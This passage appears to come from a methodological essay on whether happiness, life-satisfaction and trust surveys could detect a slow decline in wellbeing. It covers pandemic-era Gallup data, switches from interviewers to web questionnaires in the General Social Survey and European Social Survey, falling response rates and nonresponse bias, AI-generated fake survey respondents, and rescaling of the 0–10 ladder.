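A second survey in Europe, the European Commission's Eurobarometer, also found little change. It covered about 34,000 people in 34 countries. Average life satisfaction, converted to a scale from 0 to 10, was 6.66 in 2019 and 6.64 in 2020.

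Britain was an exception. Its average fell by 0.36 points in Gallup's data and by 0.38 in the Eurobarometer. But the Office for National Statistics, with more than 25,000 respondents a quarter, measured a fall of only 0.13 over the first three quarters of the year. If Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people each year, sampling error could just about explain the difference between its figure and the official one. The surveys also used different questions. British life evaluations fell in all three, but the largest estimate was almost three times the smallest.

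### Gallup's switch to the telephone

The worldwide average for 2020 has a more serious problem. Gallup had planned to interview by telephone in only 34 of more than 140 countries, but the pandemic made home visits unsafe. Gallup moved almost all of its interviewing to the telephone and completed surveys in 116 countries and areas. Gallup (2021) reported that the people who took part by telephone were more likely to be young, male, well educated, employed and living in cities.

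In Egypt, where Gallup switched from home interviews to telephone interviews, the share of people thriving rose to 18% in 2020. It fell back to 8% in 2021, when interviewers returned to people's homes. In Ethiopia, the share reached its highest level in nine years of measurement as the country descended into civil war. Across developing countries, the share thriving rose by an average of five points, while it changed little in the wealthy countries that Gallup already surveyed by telephone.

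Helliwell and colleagues checked whether the switch from in-person to telephone interviews had affected ladder scores. The average rose by 0.055 points in 61 countries that switched (excluding China) and fell by 0.049 points in 32 that had used the telephone throughout. Neither change was significant. They also cite a large British test in which telephone respondents rated their satisfaction only 0.04 points higher than people interviewed in person. They conclude that the switch probably did not hide a large worldwide fall in life evaluations.

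That seems right for a large fall. But the gap between the two groups of countries was about 0.10 points, the same as a decline of 0.02 points a year over five years. An average effect this small can also hide a large one in a single country, as it does in Egypt. India is a useful check because Gallup used both methods there in 2020. Ratings rose from 2019 by either method, so telephone interviewing didn't cause the whole increase, but people interviewed by telephone gave higher ratings.

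### One reading a year

The month of the interviews also mattered. In China, the share of people classed as thriving rose from 19% in 2019 to 31% in 2020. The 2020 interviews began in mid-September, months after the Wuhan lockdown had ended, when much of the country seemed to be back to normal, so some of the rise may have been real. But part of it probably came from reaching different people. The 2020 respondents had much higher incomes than those in 2019, and telephone interviewers could reach residents of gated communities whom face-to-face interviewers could not.

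Gallup measured Americans' life evaluations much more often, and both crises are easy to see in its figures.

| Date | Americans thriving |
|---|---|
| January 2008 | 52.0% |
| November 2008 | 46.4% |
| January 2009 | 51.2% |
| October 2019 | 55.3% |
| Late April 2020 | 46.4% |
| June 2020 | 53.7% |
| July 2020 | 52.2% |
| June 2021 | 59.2% |

Gallup (2020) found that the share of people who were thriving rose above its January 2008 level in September 2009, four months before unemployment peaked. Gallup's figure for 2008 as a whole was 48.9%, so the yearly average misses almost half of the fall between January and November.

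Life evaluations fell faster in 2020 than in the Great Recession. Gallup's *Worry and Stress Fuel Record Drop in U.S. Life Satisfaction* (2020) reports that the share of Americans rating their present life at 7 or more fell from 67.7% in the autumn of 2019 to 56.9% in late April 2020. Expectations of the future rose slightly over the same months, which limited the fall in thriving, a measure that combines present and future ratings. Gallup moved this survey from the telephone to a web panel in 2019, but both figures come from the panel.

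An annual survey could easily have missed these changes. If Gallup had interviewed 1,000 Americans in October 2019 and another 1,000 in late April 2020, with a design effect of 1.4, it would have had a 92% chance of finding a significant change in thriving, but only a 9% chance if the second set of interviews had been in June. Clifton compares an annual survey to measuring a country's economic output in one quarter and treating the result as the whole year's.

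The losses also differed by income, which the average does not show. By spring 2020, the share of people rated as thriving had fallen by 18.7 percentage points in households earning at least $120,000 a year and by 5.1 points in those earning under $24,000. By July, the richest group had regained a good part of its loss, while the share in the poorest group had fallen slightly further.

### Insensitive, resilient or too rarely measured

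Life evaluations hardly moved in 2020, perhaps because they hardly move whatever happens. Helliwell and colleagues reply that people's ratings change a lot when they lose their jobs or fall ill, and that immigrants' ratings soon approach those of people born in their new country. This is good evidence about individuals but weaker evidence about national averages because, as Deaton pointed out, few people go through such large changes at the same time.

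The American figures are better evidence, since the share of Americans who were thriving fell by nine percentage points in about six months. Clark and Lepinteur (2021), in *Pandemic Policy and Life Satisfaction in Europe*, found that life satisfaction in five countries was lower when restrictions were stricter, even after adjusting for the severity of the pandemic. So life evaluations do respond to shared hardship, at least when it is sudden.

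The case that people were resilient is stronger. Life evaluations in the United States recovered most of their loss within about two months, long before the pandemic ended. But some of this apparent resilience may be rescaling, a change in what people mean by a given answer. Worldwide, the share of people over 60 who reported health problems fell by around ten percentage points in 2020. Older people are unlikely to have become that much healthier, and may instead have been comparing themselves with people who were dangerously ill. The surveys also left out most people in hospitals and care homes, who were among the worst affected.

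Infrequent measurement explains much of the rest. Easterlin and O'Connor (2023), in *Three years of COVID-19 and life satisfaction in Europe*, found that the pandemic lowered life satisfaction in every European country they studied, usually most in 2021. By the summer of 2022, the average was back to about its level in the autumn of 2019. Comparing only those two dates would have shown almost no change, and the comparison of 2019 with 2020 came too early to capture the worst of the decline. Blanchflower and Bryson (2024), in *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?*, used six surveys and similarly found that wellbeing in Europe fell on most measures in both crises, though not by much and not everywhere. Gallup's annual data barely changed, while the Eurobarometer, which ran several times a year, detected some of the shorter-lived responses.

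Sweden doesn't fit this explanation. Gallup interviewed Swedes in April 2020, when deaths were near a peak, and found no significant change from 2019. More frequent surveys might have found a fall later, but would not have changed the April result. The samples may have been too small, since two surveys of 1,000 people can easily miss a drop of 0.2 points.

In rich countries, life evaluations probably did fall modestly, but mostly recovered before the next annual survey. In many developing countries, the survey method changed, so it is impossible to tell whether life evaluations fell.

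### From a shock to a slow decline

Missing the worst month matters much less for a slow decline, because a lasting loss will still be there at the next survey. Frequent interviewing still helps, because it lets researchers average out brief swings. For example, Gallup's *Americans' Life Ratings Slump to Five-Year Low* (2025) records a dip in thriving to 48.9% in the third quarter of 2023, possibly because of rising fuel prices, and a recovery to 52.2% one quarter later.

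A pollster can reduce this noise without paying for more interviews by spreading them over the year. If the year-level noise of 0.10 points comes entirely from swings that last less than three months, dividing 1,000 interviews among four quarters would halve it to 0.05 and lower the smallest trend detectable in ten years from 0.040 to 0.030 points a year.

Frequent surveys have already detected a gradual decline in the United States. Gallup found that the share of American workers who were thriving stayed between 57% and 60% from 2009 to 2019. It dropped to 55% in 2020, recovered in 2021 and then declined steadily to 46% by the end of 2025.

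A slow decline also gives people time to get used to it. Deaton takes seriously an objection by the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people living in hardship may report contentment because they have learned to want less. Surveys would then stop detecting the harm, even though it was just as real.

Adaptation could hide a slow decline from annual surveys. Suppose conditions worsen each year by enough to lower the average rating by 0.05 points, and people adapt so that the effect of each year's worsening shrinks by 20% a year. Both figures are assumptions. Without adaptation, the average would be half a point lower after ten years, and ten annual surveys would probably detect the trend. With adaptation, the average would level off about a quarter of a point below its starting level, even as conditions kept getting worse. A line fitted to 20 annual surveys would then fall by less than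 0.009 points a year. With year-level noise of 0.10, the surveys could detect only a decline of about 0.014 points a year or more.

People may not usually adapt this completely. Deaton notes that life evaluations seem to adapt less than daily emotions do. Blanchflower and Bryson cite a finding by Ed Diener and colleagues that people adapted completely to marriage but only partly to unemployment or severe disability, even after many years. A decline that consisted mainly of lost jobs should therefore lower ladder scores for longer than one made up of losses people can get used to. If half of each loss in the example were permanent, the fitted line would fall by 0.029 points a year, and 20 surveys would very probably detect it.

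## Changes of survey method that break a trend

A line fitted through 20 surveys measures a change in people's lives only if the pollster ran all 20 the same way. Face-to-face interviewing is expensive and fewer people now agree to it, so several of the longest series have moved to web questionnaires. Gallup switched to the telephone in 2020 as an emergency measure, but many of the moves to the web are permanent. A series break is a change of method that makes new figures not directly comparable with old ones.

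### Why an interviewer and a screen get different answers

People tend to give interviewers answers that make them look good, a tendency survey researchers call social desirability bias. It is easier to select "not too happy" in an online survey than to say it to an interviewer in your home.

Respondents may also see different choices on the web than an interviewer offers them. When NORC asks Americans how many children are ideal for a family, the web version shows "as many as you want" on the screen, while interviewers record that answer only if the respondent says it unprompted. People may also answer differently when they read a scale than when they hear it. NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS* reports that on several questions about government spending, web respondents chose an extreme such as "too much" or "too little" more often than people who spoke to an interviewer.

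The two methods also reach different people, so a gap between web and interviewer answers can combine a measurement effect (the same person answers differently) with a selection effect (different people answer). NORC's view in *What's New in 2022* is that neither method is correct.

### The redesign of the General Social Survey

NORC conducted the General Social Survey mainly face to face until 2018. In 2021, during the pandemic, 88% of its 4,032 respondents answered on the web and nearly all the others by telephone. NORC has used a mixture since then. Of the 3,544 respondents in 2022, 46% answered on the web, 44% in person, and the rest by telephone or a combination of methods.

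*Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs* (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in the 2022 survey. NORC randomly divided 15,012 households into two groups. It offered 3,844 households an in-person interview first, and those that did not respond could then answer on the web. It offered the other 11,168 the web survey first, and interviewers then followed up with about a fifth of those that had not responded.

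Wells and colleagues compared the two groups on 614 answer categories from 177 questions. Among people who used the first method they were offered, 30% of the categories differed significantly between the groups. Once the follow-up respondents were included, fewer than 4% did, which is no more than chance would produce. NORC repeated the experiment in 2024 and reported in *What's New in 2024* that the conclusions did not change.

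So the order of the two methods seems to matter little. But the experiment does not show that the mixed survey is comparable with the old face-to-face one, because both groups included web and face-to-face responses. In the web-first group 60% of respondents used the web, compared with 28% in the other group, so the difference between the groups would be at most about a third of any effect of answering online. Weighting shrinks the difference further, because each in-person follow-up in the web-first group represents about five households. If 23% of people say they are very happy and the design effect is 1.5, the smallest detectable difference between the groups is about 4.9 percentage points. Answering online would have to change the share who say they are very happy by about 15 points to produce that difference.

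NORC also directly compared web answers with those recorded by interviewers on 163 questions, adjusting for age, education and other characteristics. It classed 23 as likely to be mode-sensitive, including questions on voting, police violence and confidence in Congress. It rated the happiness question less likely to be mode-sensitive and did not assess the trust question.

### Trust and the "it depends" button

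*The Effect of Question Presentation in Web-based Surveys* (Sparkman, Wells and colleagues, 2024) reports a separate experiment that shows how sensitive the trust question can be to the answer options shown. Interviewers have always accepted "it depends" without offering it. On the web, NORC showed that option to a random part of the sample but not to the rest. The results are below.

| Year and method | Most people can be trusted | Can't be too careful | It depends |
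|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, interviewer | 33.9% | 61.5% | 4.6% |
| 2022, interviewer | 26.2% | 64.7% | 9.0% |
| 2022, web, option not shown | 31.6% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| 2022, web, option shown | 16.6% | 44.0% | 39.3% |

Generalized trust fell by about 2, 8 or 17 points in the four years to 2022, depending on which 2022 figure is used to continue the series. Showing respondents one extra answer option cut the trusting share by 15 points, three times the smallest change that two of these surveys could detect. The two web figures can be compared directly because NORC assigned the versions at random. The interviewer figure can't be compared directly with them, because people who answered on the web in 2022 were more often white, married and college-educated than people who were offered an in-person interview first and took it.

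The 2026 preprint *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* tries to correct this by weighting web and interviewer respondents separately, so that each group matches the same population totals. Across 143 questions about attitudes, interviewer results were closer to the 2016–2018 average on 70% and web results on 30%. If the web had no effect and weighting had made the two groups alike, the split should have been closer to even. The pattern remained after demographic adjustment, so differences in age or education do not fully explain it. However, people who answer on the web may differ in ways that no weight captures, and NORC still advises against analysing a single method on its own.

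### Two European surveys that moved to self-completion

The European Social Survey allows a cleaner comparison because only some countries switched from interviews to web and paper questionnaires in its tenth round. *Comparison of ESS rounds 9 and 10* (Lugtig, 2024) compares eight countries that switched with 20 that did not. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell by 0.51 points in the countries that switched and by 0.06 in the others. Many more people chose 0 when no interviewer was present.

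Reported happiness fell by 0.29 standard deviations in the countries that switched from interviewers to questionnaires, and life satisfaction fell by 0.18. In the countries that kept interviewers, none of the 108 items Lugtig compared moved by more than 0.13, so most of the fall in happiness probably came from the switch. But Lugtig cannot rule out that less trusting people were more willing to fill in a questionnaire, or that the countries that switched were changing anyway. The European Social Survey (2024) also ran both methods in the same round in Great Britain and Finland, with random assignment, to remove the effect of time.

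Austria's national social survey shows why a break is hard to interpret without such an overlap. The survey used face-to-face interviews in 2018 and web and paper questionnaires in 2023 and 2024. In *From Face-to-Face to Push-to-Web*, Penker, Eder and Hadler (2025) found that people with less education were underrepresented after the change. Within each of the later surveys, many differences between web and paper answers shrank or disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who had answered. That supports careful weighting, but it does not measure the effect of switching from interviewers to questionnaires. The organizers also changed their sampling method between 2023 and 2024, so differences between those two surveys may not be due to time alone.

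### The fall in American happiness after 2018

The General Social Survey's happiness figures fell sharply in the first survey after the move to the web. In *The happiness crash of 2020*, Peltzman (2026) calculates net happiness as the percentage of people who are "very happy" minus the percentage who are "not too happy". According to ProMarket's *Happiness Among Americans Plummeted During Covid. It Has Not Recovered Since* (2026), net happiness averaged 19 points in 2012–2018 and 2.7 points in 2021–2024, a fall of 16.2 points before rounding. Peltzman told Fortune that the fall in the Great Recession was at most 10 points and soon reversed (Gioino, 2026, *Americans are as unhappy as ever*).

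In Chicago Booth Review's *Will We Recover from the 'Happiness Crash'?* (2026), Peltzman stresses that NORC has asked "exactly the same question" since the early 1970s. Answering it on a screen is different, even if the wording is the same. Soon after the 2021 results came out, The Society Pages noted that the new online method could explain part of the change. NORC recommends that anyone reporting the 2021, 2022 or 2024 results warn readers that differences from earlier years may be due to method.

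The European results show roughly how much the method could explain. Suppose the three answers score 1, 2 and 3, and 34% of people are very happy and 12% not too happy, as in the long-run average. The standard deviation is then 0.64, so a fall of 16.2 points in net happiness equals about 0.25 standard deviations. If everyone moved to the web, a mode effect of 0.29 standard deviations, as large as the fall in Europe, would lower net happiness by about 19 points.

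If the web share in 2024 was the same as in 2022, about 62% of respondents in the three surveys answered online. A 19-point effect would then account for about 11 of the 16 points, and the smaller European figure for life satisfaction would account for about seven.

The 19-point effect is probably too large for the American survey. NORC's 2022 comparison had about 1,600 people in each mode. If answering online lowered "very happy" and raised "not too happy" by nine points each, the study would have had a better than 90% chance of detecting the difference, with an assumed design effect of 1.5 and a correction for about 560 comparisons. But on the same assumptions, it would more likely than not have missed an effect of five points on each answer, or 10 points in net happiness. An effect of that size would explain about six of the 16 points, leaving a real fall of about 10.

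The partial recovery also suggests that the change in survey method was not the only cause. In the Chicago Booth Review interview, Peltzman puts the initial drop at about 20 points and the remaining loss in 2024 at about 15. If answering online had caused the whole drop, halving the share of respondents who did so should have roughly halved the loss, to about 10 points.

Some of the differences between groups might also come from the change in survey method. ProMarket reports that net happiness fell by 17 points among white Americans and 10 among Black Americans, and by 20 among college graduates and 14 among people who had not finished high school. White and college-educated people were more likely to answer on the web when NORC offered it first, so a negative mode effect would lower their averages more. But married people were also more likely to answer on the web, and net happiness fell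 by roughly 15 points among both married and unmarried people. Differences in web use are also probably too small to explain most of the other gaps. If one group's web use was 20 percentage points higher than another's, a 10-point mode effect would make its fall only two points larger.

Peltzman also points to a simultaneous collapse in the belief that other people are fair, which he says turned from positive to negative "overnight". The survey ran the same "it depends" experiment on the fairness question. When the option was hidden on the web in 2022, the share who thought people try to be fair was 13 points below the share who thought people take advantage, but when the option was visible, it was four points above. In 2021, more people chose "fair" than "take advantage" in both versions. The fairness question therefore only weakly supports a sudden crash.

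Other surveys also show that Americans have become less satisfied, but the timing differs. Gallup's figure for thriving peaked in June 2021, the same year as the General Social Survey's lowest happiness figures, and has fallen since. Gallup did not change the mode of that survey during the pandemic, so the later fall is evidence of a real decline, although a more gradual one than Peltzman describes. The two measures can move differently because thriving also depends on people's expectations of the future.

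*If America's So Rich, How'd It Get So Sad?* describes a "chorus of gloomy sentiment" in other American data. Some long-running sentiment data also have breaks. For example, the University of Michigan Surveys of Consumers moved from the telephone to the web.

### Repairing a break

The best repair is for the pollster to run the old and new methods at the same time on random samples of the same population. The difference between the two results estimates the step. Verdoes reports in *You Get How You Ask For* that the European Social Survey is using both methods in every country in Round 12, with about half the interviews in each. In Round 13, planned for 2027–28, it will use only web and paper questionnaires, according to its *Modes of Data Collection* page. Michigan also collected web data in parallel before its change and found that the size of the effect varied by question, so one correction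 for the whole survey is not enough.

A cheaper alternative to a parallel run is a bridge sample, a smaller group that still gets the old method after the change. NORC's mixed-method surveys partly serve as a bridge between the face-to-face surveys up to 2018 and the web survey of 2021. Separate weights for each survey method make the interviewer-led responses more useful for this comparison. But respondents partly chose their own method, so the estimate of the shift caused by the new method is less reliable than one from a parallel run.

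Even a well-measured step makes a slow decline harder to detect. With ten yearly ladder surveys of 1,000 people and year-level noise of 0.10 points, the minimum detectable trend is 0.040 points a year if the method never changes. If the method changes after the fifth survey and shifts every later answer by the same unknown amount, the analyst has to fit two parallel lines, one to each half, and ignore the jump between them. Each survey then counts only by its distance from the midpoint of its own half, so the sum of squared distances in the slope formula drops from 82.5 to 20 (10 from each half). This roughly doubles the minimum detectable trend, to 0.081 points a year.

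If the analyst has an estimate of the step, with standard error s, the sum lies between those two values:

82.5 − 156.25 ÷ (2.5 + σ² ÷ s²)

Here σ is the total noise in each yearly average, 0.130 points. If the size of the step is known exactly, s is zero and the step does not make the trend harder to detect.

| Standard error of the step, in ladder points | Ten yearly surveys | Twenty yearly surveys |
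|---|---|---|
| 0 (known exactly) | 0.040 | 0.014 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.017 |
| 0.10 | 0.054 | 0.021 |
| 0.20 | 0.067 | 0.025 |
| 0.40 | 0.076 | 0.027 |
| No information | 0.081 | 0.028 |

*Minimum detectable trend in ladder points per year, with 80% power and a break halfway through the series. Assumed: SD 2.2, design effect 1.4, 1,000 interviews a year, year-level noise of 0.10 without autocorrelation.*

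A separate parallel run with 1,000 people in each mode would measure the step with a standard error of 0.116 points, since year-level noise affects both samples equally and cancels out. The minimum detectable trend over ten years would then be 0.057. With 4,000 people in each mode it would be 0.046, close to the value without a break.

Ignoring the step is worse because, like a change in question order, it can create a false trend. The European fall in life satisfaction of 0.18 standard deviations would be about 0.40 points on the ladder. A downward step of that size halfway through ten surveys would look like a decline of 0.06 points a year. An upward step could hide a real decline at the same rate.

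A break does the most damage when it coincides with the start of the decline. In the earlier example, five further surveys after 20 flat years of ladder data could detect a fall as small as 0.054 points a year. If the method changes just as the decline begins, and nobody measures the step, the earlier data no longer help and the smallest detectable fall goes back up to 0.115 points a year. The General Social Survey came close to this situation, because NORC changed its method in 2021, shortly before chatbots came into general use. Comparing 2022 with 2024 largely avoids the break, since NORC used the same design in both years, but two surveys are not enough to separate a trend from year-level noise.

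## Falling response rates and who still answers

The General Social Survey's response rate, the share of eligible people or households that complete the survey, fell from 50.5% in 2022 to 44.6% in 2024, although NORC used the same design in both years. Even if the questions and method stay the same, the measured trend can be wrong when the people who answer become less like the people who don't. Statisticians call this error nonresponse bias. It is a particular worry for measures of trust, because trusting people may be more willing to answer a stranger's questions.

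### How far response has fallen

| Survey | Response rate |
|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 82.4% (1993), 75.6% (1998), 71.4% (2012), 59.5% (2018), 17.4% (2021), 50.5% (2022), 44.6% (2024) |
| Pew telephone polls | 36% (1997), 28% (2001), 21% (2006), 9% (2012–2016), 7% (2017), 6% (2018) |
| Current Population Survey | 90% (2013), 82% (February 2020), below 70% (2024), 64% (November 2025) |

For more than 20 years, NORC got answers from about three-quarters of the people it selected for the General Social Survey. The rate held at 70% or 71% from 2000 to 2012 and then dropped (*GSS Sampling Design and Weighting*). The falls in 2016 and 2018 were larger than the survey's board had expected (Morgan 2020, *A Benchmark Comparison of the General Social Surveys*). The 2021 survey, which had no home interviews, had by far the lowest rate in the series. The rate partly recovered in 2022 (Wells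 and colleagues), and Wells, Sparkman and Bautista (2026) report the latest figure in *GSS 2024 AmeriSpeak Oversample*. The rates since 2022 use a stricter definition than those up to 2018, which may account for part of the difference.

Refusals explain almost all of the fall in response rates up to 2018. The share of selected households that refused or broke off the interview rose from 14.6% in 1993 to 35.8% in 2018. Fewer than 2% were never available. Because refusing is a choice, it is more likely than being unavailable to depend on how someone feels about strangers.

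Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, had a response rate of 36% for its telephone polls in 1997, according to *Telephone Polling On The Decline* (2019). By 2018 it was 6%. Pew's *Response rates in telephone surveys have resumed their decline* (2019) attributes the decline partly to automated sales calls, which had reached about 3.4 billion a month, and to phone software that wrongly labels pollsters' calls as spam. Pew has since moved most of its American polling to an online panel, a group of people who agree to answer surveys repeatedly. Pew's *Methodology* (2021) reports that 85% of the panel members invited to one survey took part. But the response rate was 3% when counting everyone who had earlier declined to join the panel or had dropped out.

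Even the Current Population Survey, the official source of the American unemployment rate, has this problem. The Census Bureau conducts it every month with a sample of about 60,000 households. Miller and Pitts (2026), in *More than Missing Data*, found that its response rate fell by about one percentage point per year before the pandemic and by more than two per year afterwards. A government shutdown in autumn 2025 lowered the rate further. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* gives a rate of 64% for that November, the lowest in recent history.

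The response rate had partly recovered by February 2026, but households that joined after the shutdown were still responding less than the earlier trend predicted. Households that joined before the shutdown were keeping the overall rate up, and the last of them will leave the sample by January 2027.

Lower response also means fewer interviews and more sampling error. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report to the Appropriations Committees* (2026), 20 years ago one month of data was enough to detect a change of 0.18 percentage points in the unemployment rate, and now it takes two months. A pollster can restore the sample size by contacting more people, but if the extra respondents are the same kind of people as before, the bias will remain.

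### The size of the bias

For an average or a percentage, the error from nonresponse is

bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' average − nonrespondents' average)

Suppose 35% of respondents say most people can be trusted, but 25% of nonrespondents would have said so. At the 2024 nonresponse rate of 55.4%, the survey would overstate trust by 0.554 × 10, or 5.5 percentage points. At the 1993 rate, the overstatement would be 1.8 points. If the gap between respondents and nonrespondents had stayed at 10 points, the falling response rate alone could have hidden a decline in trust of nearly four points.

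The same applies to life evaluations. If respondents rate their lives 0.4 points higher than nonrespondents, a fall in the response rate from 60% to 45% raises the survey's overstatement of the average rating from 0.16 to 0.22 points. This increase would hide a real decline of 0.06 points, however many people the pollster interviewed.

As with question order, a constant bias would cancel out of a trend. The trend could be misleading, though, if either part of the formula changes at the same time as the thing being measured.

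### Who answers

The best evidence on volunteering comes from a 2009 study by Katharine Abraham, Sara Helms and Stanley Presser. They studied people who had answered questions about volunteering in the Current Population Survey and whom the government then asked to take part in a second survey, on how they spent their time. Those who took part in the second survey had reported much more volunteering in the first than those who did not. The difference also appeared within demographic groups. Abraham and her colleagues argued that this could explain why surveys had not shown volunteering declining along with other measures of community life.

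*What Low Response Rates Mean for Telephone Surveys* (Keeter, Hatley and colleagues) compared Pew's telephone polls, which had a response rate of about 9%, with government surveys that had much higher rates.

| Activity or status | Government survey | Pew telephone poll |
|---|---|---|
| Worked with neighbours on a local problem | 8% | 46% |
| Took part in a civic or service association | 6% | 15% |
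| Contacted a public official | 10% | 25% |
| Registered to vote | 63% | 70% |

Pew's polls also included too many people who said they trusted their neighbours. The comparison had no closer measure of trust in people generally, so the evidence that surveys overstate it is still partly indirect.

Nonresponse probably does not explain all of the largest gap, between 8% and 46% for working with neighbours. For it to do so, about 52% of the people who had worked with their neighbours would have had to answer Pew's call, compared with 5% of everyone else. Differences in the surrounding questions may explain some of the gap. For civic associations, nonresponse alone would explain the gap if the two response rates were about 23% and 8%, which is much more plausible.

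### A five-point fall that disappears

Suppose NORC selects 2,000 people in each of two years, and true generalized trust falls from 35% to 30% between them. The response rates in this example are assumed, but they produce overall rates of 59% and 44%, which are close to those of the General Social Survey in 2018 and 2024.

In the first year, 700 of the 2,000 people selected are trusting, and 66% of them respond, giving 462 interviews. Of the other 1,300, 55% respond, giving 715. Trusting people therefore make up 462 of the 1,177 respondents, or 39.3%.

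By the second year, the response rate has fallen to 57% among trusting people and has fallen further, to 38%, among less trusting people. NORC interviews 342 of the 600 trusting people and 532 of the other 1,400. Measured trust is 342 out of 874, or 39.1%, which is almost unchanged even though one adult in twenty has stopped trusting others.

Only the ratio between the two groups' response rates affects the result. If p is the true share of trusting people and k is their response rate divided by everyone else's, then

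measured share = k × p ÷ (k × p + 1 − p)

In the first year k was 1.2. The next table shows what the survey would find in the second year with different values of k.

| Ratio in the second year | Measured trust | Measured change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30.0% | −9.3 |
| 1.2 | 34.0% | −5.3 |
| 1.35 | 36.7% | −2.6 |
| 1.5 | 39.1% | −0.1 |
| 1.7 | 42.1% | +2.9 |

Even the decline in the middle row would be hard to detect. With the sample size and design effect assumed earlier for the trust question, the survey would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall, but only about a 30% chance of detecting a 2.6-point fall. The survey could also overstate a decline. As the first row shows, it would report nearly double the real fall if less trusting people became as willing to respond as everyone else.

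### Why weighting leaves most of the error

Weighting by age, sex, education and other known characteristics works well when those characteristics explain the difference between respondents and nonrespondents. For example, Keeter and colleagues found that graduates were overrepresented in Pew's samples by 12 to 15 percentage points, which weighting can correct.

Weighting by education cannot correct for trusting people responding more often than distrustful people with the same education. Suppose that in the second year of the example a third of adults have degrees, and that trust is 44% among graduates and 23% among everyone else, for a true average of 30%. If trusting people are 1.5 times as likely to respond in both groups, measured trust will be 54% among graduates and 31% among the rest. Weighting the two groups by their share of the population gives an average of 38.7%, compared with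 39.1% without weighting, which removes about half a point of a nine-point error.

To correct the rest, NORC would need to know the true level of trust in the population, which is what it is trying to measure. Pew could in principle weight its polls to match the government's figure for volunteering. But that figure also comes from a survey, and Keeter and colleagues warn that this weighting would not necessarily make other estimates more accurate.

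### The case that low response does little harm

Response rates have fallen much further than the accuracy of most surveys. Pew's polls overstated voter registration by about as much in 2014, when 9% of people responded, as in 1996, when 37% did. On 13 questions about health, lifestyle and personal circumstances, they differed from government surveys by an average of 2.8 percentage points in 2012 and 2.7 in 2016. They also closely matched the General Social Survey on party loyalty. Research Live's *Telephone response rates fall to 9%, says Pew report* describes an earlier comparison in which Pew made extra efforts to raise one survey's response rate to 22% and got results broadly similar to those of a survey with a 9% rate.

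Under the formula, even a 6% response rate causes no bias if respondents and nonrespondents have the same average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics accepts that response rates are a poor guide to bias, citing Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva's 2008 review of many studies.

Respondents do not always look better off, either. In Pew's polls, 51% of people rated their health as excellent or very good, compared with 59% in the government survey, and slightly too many reported receiving food stamps or unemployment benefits. This suggests that a telephone poll could understate life evaluations.

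Direct tests for trust offer limited reassurance. Das and Forrester (2024), in *Social Trust and its Impact on Survey Response Rates*, compared the General Social Survey's response rates with its measures of trust from 1975 to 2016 and found no sign that they moved together. As they acknowledge, they could observe trust only among people who responded. Their test would also find no relationship in the example above, where less trusting people drop out and measured trust stays level while the response rate falls by 15 points. Their data also end before response rates reached their lowest levels.

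Brookings cites an estimate that nonresponse bias may not appear until the response rate falls below 30%. The main General Social Survey has stayed above that except in 2021, while Pew's telephone polls and panel are far below it. But no single threshold can be right for every question, because the gap between respondents and nonrespondents is different for volunteering than for party loyalty.

Nonresponse bias can also appear in a survey that had none before. Brookings describes a study that linked the Current Population Survey to tax records and found that nonresponse did not bias income estimates before the pandemic but biased them upward from 2020 onwards. The Census Bureau could publish corrected weights because the tax records showed what nonrespondents earned, but no equivalent record exists of whom people trust.

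Nonresponse would be most misleading if the people harmed by AI were more likely to stop answering surveys, because the bias would then grow with the harm. Miller and Pitts cite a 2021 study by Cai and Baker, which found that people without work were more likely to be missing from later rounds of the Current Population Survey. If AI put many people out of work and some of them stopped answering, surveys would understate unemployment and overstate average life evaluations.

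The accuracy of polls is also getting harder to check. When Pew compared its polls with the Current Population Survey, that survey had a response rate of 87%. The rate is now below 70%. A poll can keep matching the survey even as both become less accurate.

### When AI answers the questionnaire

AI creates a newer problem for online surveys because some respondents may not be people. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI system could complete online questionnaires while posing as an invented person. It kept its answers consistent with that person's background and passed nearly all standard checks for careless or automated responses.

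Opt-in panels are the most exposed to false respondents because anyone can sign up, often for small payments, and one operator could in principle run many accounts. If 20% of a panel's answers came from AI systems that chose "most people can be trusted" 60% of the time, and real respondents chose it 30% of the time, measured trust would be six points too high. As the share of AI answers grew, measured trust would rise even if real respondents' answers stayed the same.

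An address-based probability sample is much harder to flood, because the pollster chooses households at random from a list of addresses and nobody can volunteer. In the General Social Survey, NORC does not let anyone else replace the person it selected, and online respondents use a unique login. Paper questionnaires are another obstacle. Pew Research Center's *2021 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2021) describes a survey that contacted people by post and had a response rate of 29%. About three in five of its respondents filled in a paper form.

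The remaining risk is that someone NORC selected has an AI system answer the survey. That may be tempting, since the survey usually takes at least 90 minutes. If 46% of respondents answered on the web, as in 2022, and a tenth of those used AI this way, the same 30-point difference in answers would raise measured trust by 1.4 points.

NORC's random split of households into web-first and interview-first groups offers a possible check for AI answers, which would affect the web-first group more. But some people in both groups answer online, so at 2022 web shares the groups would differ by only about one point, far too little to detect with samples of this size.

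## Whether a 7 out of 10 keeps its meaning over decades

A flat average can hide a decline if a 7 in 2045 describes a worse life than a 7 did in 2025, even when real people from every group keep answering truthfully. Respondents decide for themselves what the best and worst possible lives at the ends of the ladder look like, and they may decide differently as the world around them changes. This is called rescaling, though some researchers call it scale norming.

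### A scale with two movable ends

Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, use a simple model of how people turn a feeling into a number:

reported score = (latent satisfaction − k) ÷ d

Latent satisfaction is how satisfied someone really is, measured on the scale that people used in the first year. Today, a reported score of 0 corresponds to a latent satisfaction of k, and each additional point corresponds to an increase of d. In the first year, k was 0 and d was 1, so the reported score equaled latent satisfaction.

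In a shift, both ends of a person's scale move by the same amount. If both rise by 2 points, a person with a latent satisfaction of 8 reports 6. In a stretch, the bottom stays in place and the top rises. If the scale becomes 10% longer, the same person reports 7.3. In both cases, people give the same life a lower score than before. After bad years the ends may move down instead, which raises the score.

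If the levels people have in mind for the two ends of the scale shift steadily together, the reported trend equals the true trend minus the yearly shift. If the ends move further apart, later changes in the reported average also become smaller. On a scale that is 25% longer, a true fall of 0.10 points lowers the reported average by only 0.08.

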